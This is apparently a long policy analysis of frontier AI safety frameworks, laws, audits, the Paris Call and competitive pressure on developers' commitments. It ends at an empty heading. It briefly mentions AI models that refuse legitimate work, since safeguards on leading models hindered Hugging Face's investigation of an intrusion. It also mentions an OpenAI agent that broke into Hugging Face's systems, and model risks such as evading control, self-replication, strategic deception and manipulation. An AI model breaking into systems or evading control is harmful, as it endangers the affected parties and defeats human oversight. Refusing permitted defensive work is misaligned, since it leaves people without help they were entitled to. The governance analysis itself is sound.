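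SB 53 followed two months later. It requires developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security. It also made the duty law for every large frontier developer, including those that had signed nothing. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk numerically, to cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only to certain causes, such as a model evading control or giving expert-level help with a weapon.

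California left the promise to stop out of SB 53, which doesn't forbid a company to release a model that has crossed a threshold, even if its safeguards are inadequate. But a company that has made its own promise to stop must keep it or change its framework. In METR's comparison, Amazon's and xAI's frameworks contained no conditions for halting development. SB 53 could therefore penalise one developer for continuing, but not another in the same position that had never promised to stop.

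The evidence of borrowing is clearest in California. In its findings, the legislature describes such frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had adopted voluntarily. It adds that a law was still needed because not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. The findings show that the duty came from industry, but not which document the drafters used, because they don't mention Anthropic or Seoul. New York's findings use almost the same words, which is strong evidence that New York copied California.

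Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 would require companies to "maintain and publish safety and security frameworks". Under five other proposed duties, they would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, and respond to updated standards. Compulsory independent evaluation is a substantial addition to California's version. The published summary includes neither thresholds nor a duty to stop, though the government could add either when it drafts the law.

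Piper Alderman reports that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in a parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October, so the immediate source is Australian. The EU Code also calls the document a "safety and security framework", which suggests but doesn't prove European influence. The duty to respond to updated standards may matter more, because it could bring later industry standards into Australian law without a new act of parliament, depending on whose standards the government chose to recognise.

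### Checking compliance or checking adequacy

Illinois's SB 315 adds to the American version of the duty by requiring every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law of its kind. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor also gets access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can forbid copying or note-taking to protect its secrets.

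The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. This would give outsiders much better evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments than the company's own reports do.

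But the auditor doesn't have to consider whether the framework is strict enough. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer that sets a lenient threshold and applies it properly can pass. A developer that sets a stricter threshold but forgets a safeguard it promised would get a worse report, even if its model is safer.

A federal proposal would have asked auditors to judge the framework as well. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether a frontier developer's measures were adequate for dealing with catastrophic risk and, if not, recommend changes. The draft did not require companies to follow the recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version they introduced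 would.

The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with an emergency power to shut models down and a licensing scheme for the largest companies. An under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would enforce it. He says the bill doesn't require reducing catastrophic risk below any particular level. Mowshowitz had not read the whole bill, so his description is weak evidence about its details. Auditors could also demand improvements without a fixed level in the law, so his description doesn't settle whether the bill keeps the aide's promise.

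Both proposals would block state laws on the development of AI models. The June draft would have blocked them for three years. The FRONTIER Act would do so permanently, according to Mowshowitz, who warns that nobody could enforce the rules if the under secretary lost interest. Neither proposal had become law by early October 2026, so the only audit mandate in American law was still the one in Illinois, which requires audits of compliance.

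There are reasonable arguments for starting with audits of whether a company keeps its written promises, before auditing whether those promises are adequate. An auditor can compare the company's conduct with its promises, and others can check the result. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk society should accept, and it would be strange to leave that decision to a private firm paid by the company it audits. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The shortage would be worse for audits of adequacy, which are harder to do.

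A compliance audit is still insufficient, because it checks a company against its own promises, which the company can make easy to keep. Licensing, as in the June draft, would at least let the government remove auditors who approved weak frameworks. An adequacy audit would still need a standard for judging the frameworks. Without one from a regulator or a formal standards body, auditors would probably turn to the Forum's reports and other companies' frameworks. They could then catch a company that fell below its peers, but they would be less likely to find that all the companies had set their requirements too low.

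### What a breach costs today

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Law | Who can be fined | For what | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking their own framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Breaking the Act's rules; refusing the Commission's requests, measures or evaluations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026; August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
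| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The same as in California, and failing to have an audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | Breaking the proposed duties | "Significant penalties" | Undecided |

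Only the attorney general of each state can seek the main penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish some information, but these penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore fail to report a critical incident in California without facing a fine under SB 53, although other laws might still apply.

California's fines are much smaller than the EU's. For a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the highest EU fine is €600 million. A $1 million fine in California would take less than half an hour's revenue from a company that earns $20 billion a year. Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take hundreds to match the EU figure. Such a company is more likely to worry about what a lawsuit would reveal, or what customers and investors would think, than about the fine itself.

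The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost far more than any fine. It is the only regulator in the table that can now both assess whether a developer has done enough to reduce a systemic risk and punish a developer that hasn't. But under Article 55, the Commission has to show how much is enough. A company that departs from a Forum report could argue that the report was only advice and that the company's own method was just as good.

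## Which developers and countries are left out?

The Commission and the American states can punish a developer only if their laws apply to it, and the Frontier Model Forum's reports describe the practices of six American companies. A Chinese company that publishes its model for anyone to download may face little pressure from either the laws or the reports. Coverage therefore depends a good deal on voluntary commitments and who has signed them.

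### Who has signed what

The table compares fifteen developers as of the date at the head of each column. The membership column uses the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The Seoul column covers the sixteen original signatories, and the column for the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter uses the Commission's first list of signatories. Other companies may have signed either text since.

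| Developer | Forum member (December 2025) | Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | EU Code, safety chapter (August 2025) | Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Framework in METR's comparison (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
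| Amazon (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | No, refused | No | Yes |
| xAI (US) | No | Yes | Yes, this chapter only | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; 2026 unconfirmed |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver (South Korea) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| G42 (UAE) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | No | Yes | No | No | No; 2026 unconfirmed |
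| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No | No; 2026 unconfirmed |
| Alibaba (China) | No | No | No | No | No; 2026 unconfirmed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | No | No | No | No | No; 2026 unconfirmed |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have a "yes" in every column. Google and Amazon lack only the Paris Call. Meta has stayed out of both the Paris Call and the EU Code, and it also opposes a joint standards authority. The four Chinese developers have one "yes" between them, for Zhipu's signature at Seoul. Zhipu promised there to publish a framework by February 2025, but METR's comparison ten months after that deadline did not include one.

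A "no" can have reasons other than refusal. Some companies may not meet the Forum's conditions for membership, and a company with few European customers has little reason to sign a European code. A company with a "no" in the last column may still have a framework that outsiders can't read. Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code, so it may have given one to the AI Office.

Some companies outside the Forum have joined other industry bodies. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 36 other founders, including Microsoft, SpaceX, Naver and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The alliance builds and shares useful open-source security tools, but these are not a substitute for limits on dangerous models.

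### What the Paris Call asks

The Paris Call is the latest attempt to get governments and developers to support the same text. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty participants on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and the signatories made promises about evaluation, responsibility and information sharing.

The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", most of which are the companies' own. Common technical standards and testing methods would support it, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories will also publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and create a public repository. If they do, outsiders could at last compare two companies' results. But the declaration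 sets no deadline, doesn't define "non-sensitive", and leaves open who will write the standards.

Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support testing by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows hardly any outside testing today could argue that it is keeping its word by continuing as before.

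The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers will build mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". Covering internal use matters because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has no control over copies running on other people's computers. For that case, the signatories acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards, for example through abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests), but don't promise to do anything about it.

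The signatories also recognised the value of classifying incidents consistently, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments committed to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which is one of the easier promises to check because it mainly requires finding out whether a channel exists.

### Who signed it

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

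The Dutch government's longer list may include states that took part in the meeting but did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the leaders of all three extra states took part. Japan decided not to join the declaration, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister's part in the discussion but does not mention a signature. Six is therefore the better-supported number of signatories on the day, although the declaration remains open to others.

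Several of the ten companies are not frontier developers, so the coverage is narrower than it sounds. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs makes image models. Hugging Face could matter more than either, since many people get open-weight models from its site, but the declaration contains no specific commitments for companies that host other people's models.

The most important absences are those of the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the European Union sent no official representative. This is odd given the EU's powers over frontier developers.

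CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works to prevent major AI risks, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc added that it contains no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a director at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents but expected them to fail without regulators to follow up.

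They are right about the current text, but its lack of enforcement need not be fatal at this stage. The Seoul Commitments had no enforcement either, and sixteen months later California turned their main duty into law. The lack of limits may be the more serious fault, because a legislature that copied the Paris Call would have no threshold to enforce.

### China's parallel commitments

Chinese developers have made similar promises at home. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close ties to the government, published safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Whether Moonshot signed is unconfirmed. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

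These commitments resemble the Seoul commitments on testing, internal responsibility and disclosure. But a company that signs them doesn't have to set a threshold for intolerable risk, or promise not to deploy a model that exceeds it. They are therefore weaker on the content test than the Seoul commitments, which were already vague.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It is the nearest Chinese equivalent to an American framework and uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it means suspending development, deployment or both.

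The two organisations also helped to test recent American and Chinese models against these lines. None crossed a red line, but most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Those results are now too old to be reassuring about current models. An update in February 2026 covered five areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception.

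Much of the framework resembles those of American developers. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its yellow lines are similar to Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels. It goes further than Amazon's or xAI's framework on halting development. It also covers accidents and broader risks to society, which most American frameworks leave out.

The Shanghai framework differs from Anthropic's mainly in who has adopted it. Anthropic's framework binds Anthropic, but the Shanghai framework is a proposal to the industry, and as far as is known, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have not publicly committed to it.

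What those four companies have published is mostly about tests and tools:

- DeepSeek, in a September 2025 article in *Nature*, rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, on a level with an early version of GPT-4o. It warned that users could retrain a public model and weaken its protections.
- Alibaba released Qwen3Guard the same month, a family of models that sort questions and answers into safe, controversial and unsafe.
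- Moonshot's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model gave results from deliberate attempts to obtain harmful and criminal material.
- Zhipu signed at Seoul, and its founder, Jie Tang, later signed an appeal for international limits on AI, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. So did Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse.

None of these publications commits a company in advance to stopping a release if it gets a particular result. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four published a full framework during 2026. Tang's signature doesn't bind Zhipu, but it is some evidence that not all Chinese developers reject limits on principle.

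Chinese law requires companies to test most public chatbots and file them with the authorities before launch, a requirement that voluntary American frameworks lack. But the tests concentrate on forbidden content, including political content, so a model could pass and still give a novice useful help with a pathogen.

### Why a few absentees matter

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the developers with the fewest entries in the table are among those whose models are hardest to control after release.

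Covering nine developers out of ten doesn't provide nine-tenths of the protection, because one release of a model's weights makes its abilities available to everybody. A developer that keeps its weights private can later add a filter or close a suspicious account, but it can't recall weights it has published, and anyone with modest skill can train away the refusals. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If nine are perfectly reliable but the tenth is certain to publish, the chance is zero.

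The four-month figure is an estimate of the lag in general capability, and the lag in a particular dangerous capability could be shorter or longer. For example, a developer that leaves virus research out of its training data might trail by much longer in biology than in programming.

Open weights also help people defend themselves. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safeguards on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, as Raj reports. A minimum that prohibited open weights outright would have denied Hugging Face this option.

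Even if it leaves out other developers, a minimum that covers the leaders would still apply to most new dangers when they first appear, because these usually emerge in the leading models. A leading developer that tests properly will find a dangerous ability before other developers' models have it. It can then restrict access, warn governments and give defenders time to prepare. For example, if a model learns to break into a common type of server in January, software companies could have until May to fix the flaw before an open-weight model can do the same.

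The value of four months' warning depends on what defenders can do in that time. They can repair a great deal of software, though hospitals and water companies often run old systems that nobody updates. Preparing for a new biological threat takes longer. Four months is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine, and even less time to pass a law on who may buy synthetic DNA. The warning also has to reach the people who need it, but the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its members.

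The reply also depends on the assumption that the minimum covers the leading developers. That is a fair assumption for the Seoul Commitments and the EU Code, both of which Google signed, but a poor one for the Paris Call. The assumption would also fail if a developer outside the minimum took the lead, even in one narrow field such as protein design.

Rules for the leading developers can delay a danger and give warning of it, which may save many lives. Once other developers catch up, the least careful of them decides what the public can download.

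### Countries that write the rules and countries that receive the models

Outside the United States and China, only France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had developers among the first Seoul signatories, so they have some connection to the companies whose practice becomes the standard. Most countries have no such developer. Their citizens use the models and bear part of the risk, but companies that answer to other governments set the thresholds.

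In November 2025, two policy staff at the Paris Peace Forum co-signed a call for mid-sized economies to cooperate on advanced AI. According to the Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), the note behind the call, by Bengio and others, warned that countries without cutting-edge models or the computing hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". This slightly overstates the problem, because a country without a frontier developer can still set conditions for access to its market, test models itself, or join others in writing standards. A year later, Canada, Australia and Japan were taking quite different approaches.

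Canada and a Canadian company, Cohere, both signed the Paris Call. Prime Minister Mark Carney had already signed a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. Canada also agreed with Britain to develop interoperable security standards, according to the joint announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. So far, Canada's international promises are voluntary. Its government wants to help build the technology as well as govern it, and Global News reports that it is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere. This gives Canada more influence than most countries of its size, but also a financial interest in one of the companies it may have to regulate.

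Australia, which has no frontier developer, was not among the Call's signatories and announced its own plan for mandatory protections the next day.

Japan took part in the Paris meeting and agreed with much of the diagnosis, but its government did not sign the Call. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described loss of control as a cross-border security challenge. According to ASCII.jp, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said Japan should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Takaichi prefers to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched through the G7 in 2023. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* reports that she wants to host an AI summit soon. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, signed the Call.

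G7 ministers updated the reporting framework for Japan's Hiroshima process in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts that summer didn't mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Japan declined to sign the Paris Call, even though it cites the Hiroshima process as groundwork.

Britain has tried to gain influence through expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and other governments value its findings, but it relies largely on developers to grant access voluntarily. In September 2026, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* noted reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If those reports are right, even a country with one of the world's best testing teams can't count on getting access to new models.

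The British government hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion, and proposes letting independent experts check how developers manage risks. The G20 includes the American and Chinese governments, so an agreement there could fill the main gap in the Paris Call. Most countries that only receive the models would still be excluded from the negotiations. Sierra Leone, whose leader joined the talks in Paris, belongs to the G20 only through the African Union.

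## Do companies keep their commitments when rivals do not?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have joined every scheme in the comparison of fifteen developers. Joining matters only if a company then keeps its commitments, which is hardest when doing so would lose customers to a competitor that has promised less. Researchers have some evidence on whether companies keep their promises in ordinary times. They have much less on what companies do under that kind of pressure, though there were a few cases in 2026.

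### Scoring companies against their promises

The most thorough study covers an older set of promises. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects from testing to watermarking, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reports its models' limitations. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

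The researchers used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

| Score | Frontier Model Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%) | None |
| 60% to 79% | Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%), Meta (67%) | None |
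| 40% to 59% | None | IBM (53%), Nvidia (50%), Salesforce (50%), Cohere (43%) |
| Below 40% | None | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37% each), Apple (13%) |

The average score was 53%. Members of the Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but this gap is weak evidence that membership makes companies keep their word. Membership itself helped companies earn one of the thirty points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, though that explains little of the gap. A bigger problem is that all six members were among the seven companies that signed in the first round, so the study can't separate the effect of the Forum from whatever led those companies to sign early. Some of the commitments also suit companies that train powerful models better than companies that mostly build products on other firms' models.

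The scores varied even more by type of promise. Watermarking and related methods of tracing AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Protecting model weights scored lowest, at 23% in the detailed results (the abstract gives 17%), and eleven companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34%. Reporting what a model can do also helps to advertise it, and all sixteen companies did so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had tested their models for all the risks that the commitments name.

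A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company may have good reasons for not providing any, such as the risk that details of how it guards its weights could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children for its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether a promise changed anything, since a company may have promised what it was already doing.

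There is less evidence on the Seoul Commitments. The simplest promise was to publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one. Outside assessments of compliance with the harder promises are limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised external audits exist. There seems to be no equivalent of the White House study for conduct under California's SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year.

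Anthropic has at least published a list of its own failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin its policy mentioned. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. There was a case for both changes, since rushed tests are often poor, but they also show that a company can bring its rules and conduct into line by loosening the rules as well as by improving its conduct.

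### When the promise itself changes

A company that weakens a commitment before it has to act on it will not appear to have broken it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, the strength of the obligation or what follows from a test result.

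Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the only number from its threshold for automated AI research, though its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates".

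The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting each of these as a strengthening lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment to 48%. A simple count also gives a trivial edit the same weight as the removal of a promise to stop. The coding relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's own model, and no second human coder checked the results. When other Claude models recoded a sample, they classified slightly fewer changes as weakening, but still a large majority. Existing promises have therefore tended to get weaker even as the frameworks have grown longer.

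When companies published an account of a material change, 64% of the time they did not explain what had changed and in which direction, and 30% of the time they did not even indicate the kind of commitment affected. They failed to describe weakenings clearly more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%). Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and his data can't show how many of the weakenings were a response to competitors. Investigating that requires looking at the frameworks' provisions on rivals.

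### The competitor clauses

OpenAI has the most explicit competitor clause. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

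Google DeepMind takes rivals into account in its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable, not through a separate clause. Whether it releases a model that has crossed a misuse threshold depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Similarly, the framework recommends a level of security for the model weights, but the company may settle for less if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

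OpenAI's version is stricter in several ways. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, whereas Google DeepMind may only need to match them. These passages of Google DeepMind's framework also don't require it to tell the public that a competitor's behaviour changed its decision. The summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

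But OpenAI's framework also has a provision similar to Google DeepMind's rule. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI could therefore give weight to a rival's poor safeguards in an ordinary decision without invoking its competitor clause or meeting the three conditions.

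Both policies have a reasonable argument behind them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help does little for public safety. Google DeepMind goes further and observes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. The argument works best when the two models are interchangeable, but they rarely are. A second model may have more users, be easier to trick, or succeed at a step where the first one fails. The argument's baseline also moves with every careless release, and the Forum's own reports warn that this can let risk build up in small steps.

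### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, took no account of rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI says the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

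Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. Separately, it recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them.

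Anthropic's central reason is a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting well alone. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

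Anthropic gave further reasons from its experience with the old policy:

- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
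- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, which should stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is a fair point in its favour, because a weak rule under the old name would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

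The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its model until it does.

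The industry is probably in a situation between these two, where several developers are close together and at least one of them has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. The policy contains no duty to delay in that case. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but every company has that freedom.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

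The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is partly right. Anthropic changed the policy publicly before it reached the point of having to pause, and it had always described the policy as something it would revise. But people relied on the promise as a sign of what the company would do when safety became expensive, and a promise that lasts only until then can't serve that purpose. At Seoul, Anthropic also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds, and Version 3.0 contains no unconditional promise of that kind. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets signatories choose their thresholds and change their approach if they explain why. That is probably an adequate defense, but any other signatory could use it too.

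The collective action argument is harder to dismiss, because a lone pause might achieve little. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to judge themselves. A developer that believes the world is safer with it at the frontier has a reason to keep going in almost any race, and the second and third most careful developers can believe the same about themselves.

### A model with three developers

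A simple model shows what happens if everyone reasons this way. Three developers hold safeguards at levels 4, 3 and 1, where a higher number means stronger protection. Each may drop to the lowest level among its rivals. The developer at 4 looks at the others, sees a 1 and drops to 1. So does the developer at 3. The third has no lower rival to follow and stays where it is. If all of them use the permission, the final level is the lowest starting level:

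min(4, 3, 1) = 1

Now suppose a law lifts the third developer to level 3. The developer at 4 may still drop, but only to 3, and everyone ends there:

min(4, 3, 3) = 3

The law directly changed one developer's safeguards and kept the other two from falling to level 1. Requiring level 3 only of the two careful developers would do less. Their safeguards would stop falling at level 3, but the third developer's would remain at level 1, and an attacker would use its model.

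The actual policies differ from this rule. OpenAI's clause requires a developer to stay above the careless rival. If both careful developers had that clause and the levels were whole numbers, they would stop at 2, which is better than 1 but still much closer to the worst developer than to the best. Google DeepMind's passages on rivals are closer to the rule in the model.

Under Anthropic's policy, its duties to delay depend partly on its rivals' standards. If Anthropic is the developer at 4 and has no clear lead, neither duty applies while a rival is at 1. If a law raises that rival to a level that Anthropic accepts as strong, and Anthropic can verify this, the second duty applies. If all three developers adopted this policy, each would have to hold to a strong standard only while the other two did. The policy could therefore sustain a high standard once it existed, but would not oblige any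 of them to go first. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses, which may soon give Anthropic a little more information, although only about models already on sale.

The model is incomplete, because the clauses permit a company to lower its safeguards but don't require it to. A company that does so may lose customers such as banks and hospitals, and plaintiffs could use the abandoned precautions as evidence against it in court. Suppose that dropping from level 4 to level 1 would save a developer $200 million a year in testing and delays but cost it $300 million in lost contracts and legal risk. It would then stay at level 4 whatever its rivals did. If fiercer competition raised the saving to $400 million, it would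 drop. The model also leaves out that companies can copy each other's stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

The model also assumes that everyone can see each other's level on a single scale. But the frameworks' thresholds and labels barely match, so a developer that wants to relax its safeguards can usually find some way in which a rival looks worse.

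### The record of 2026

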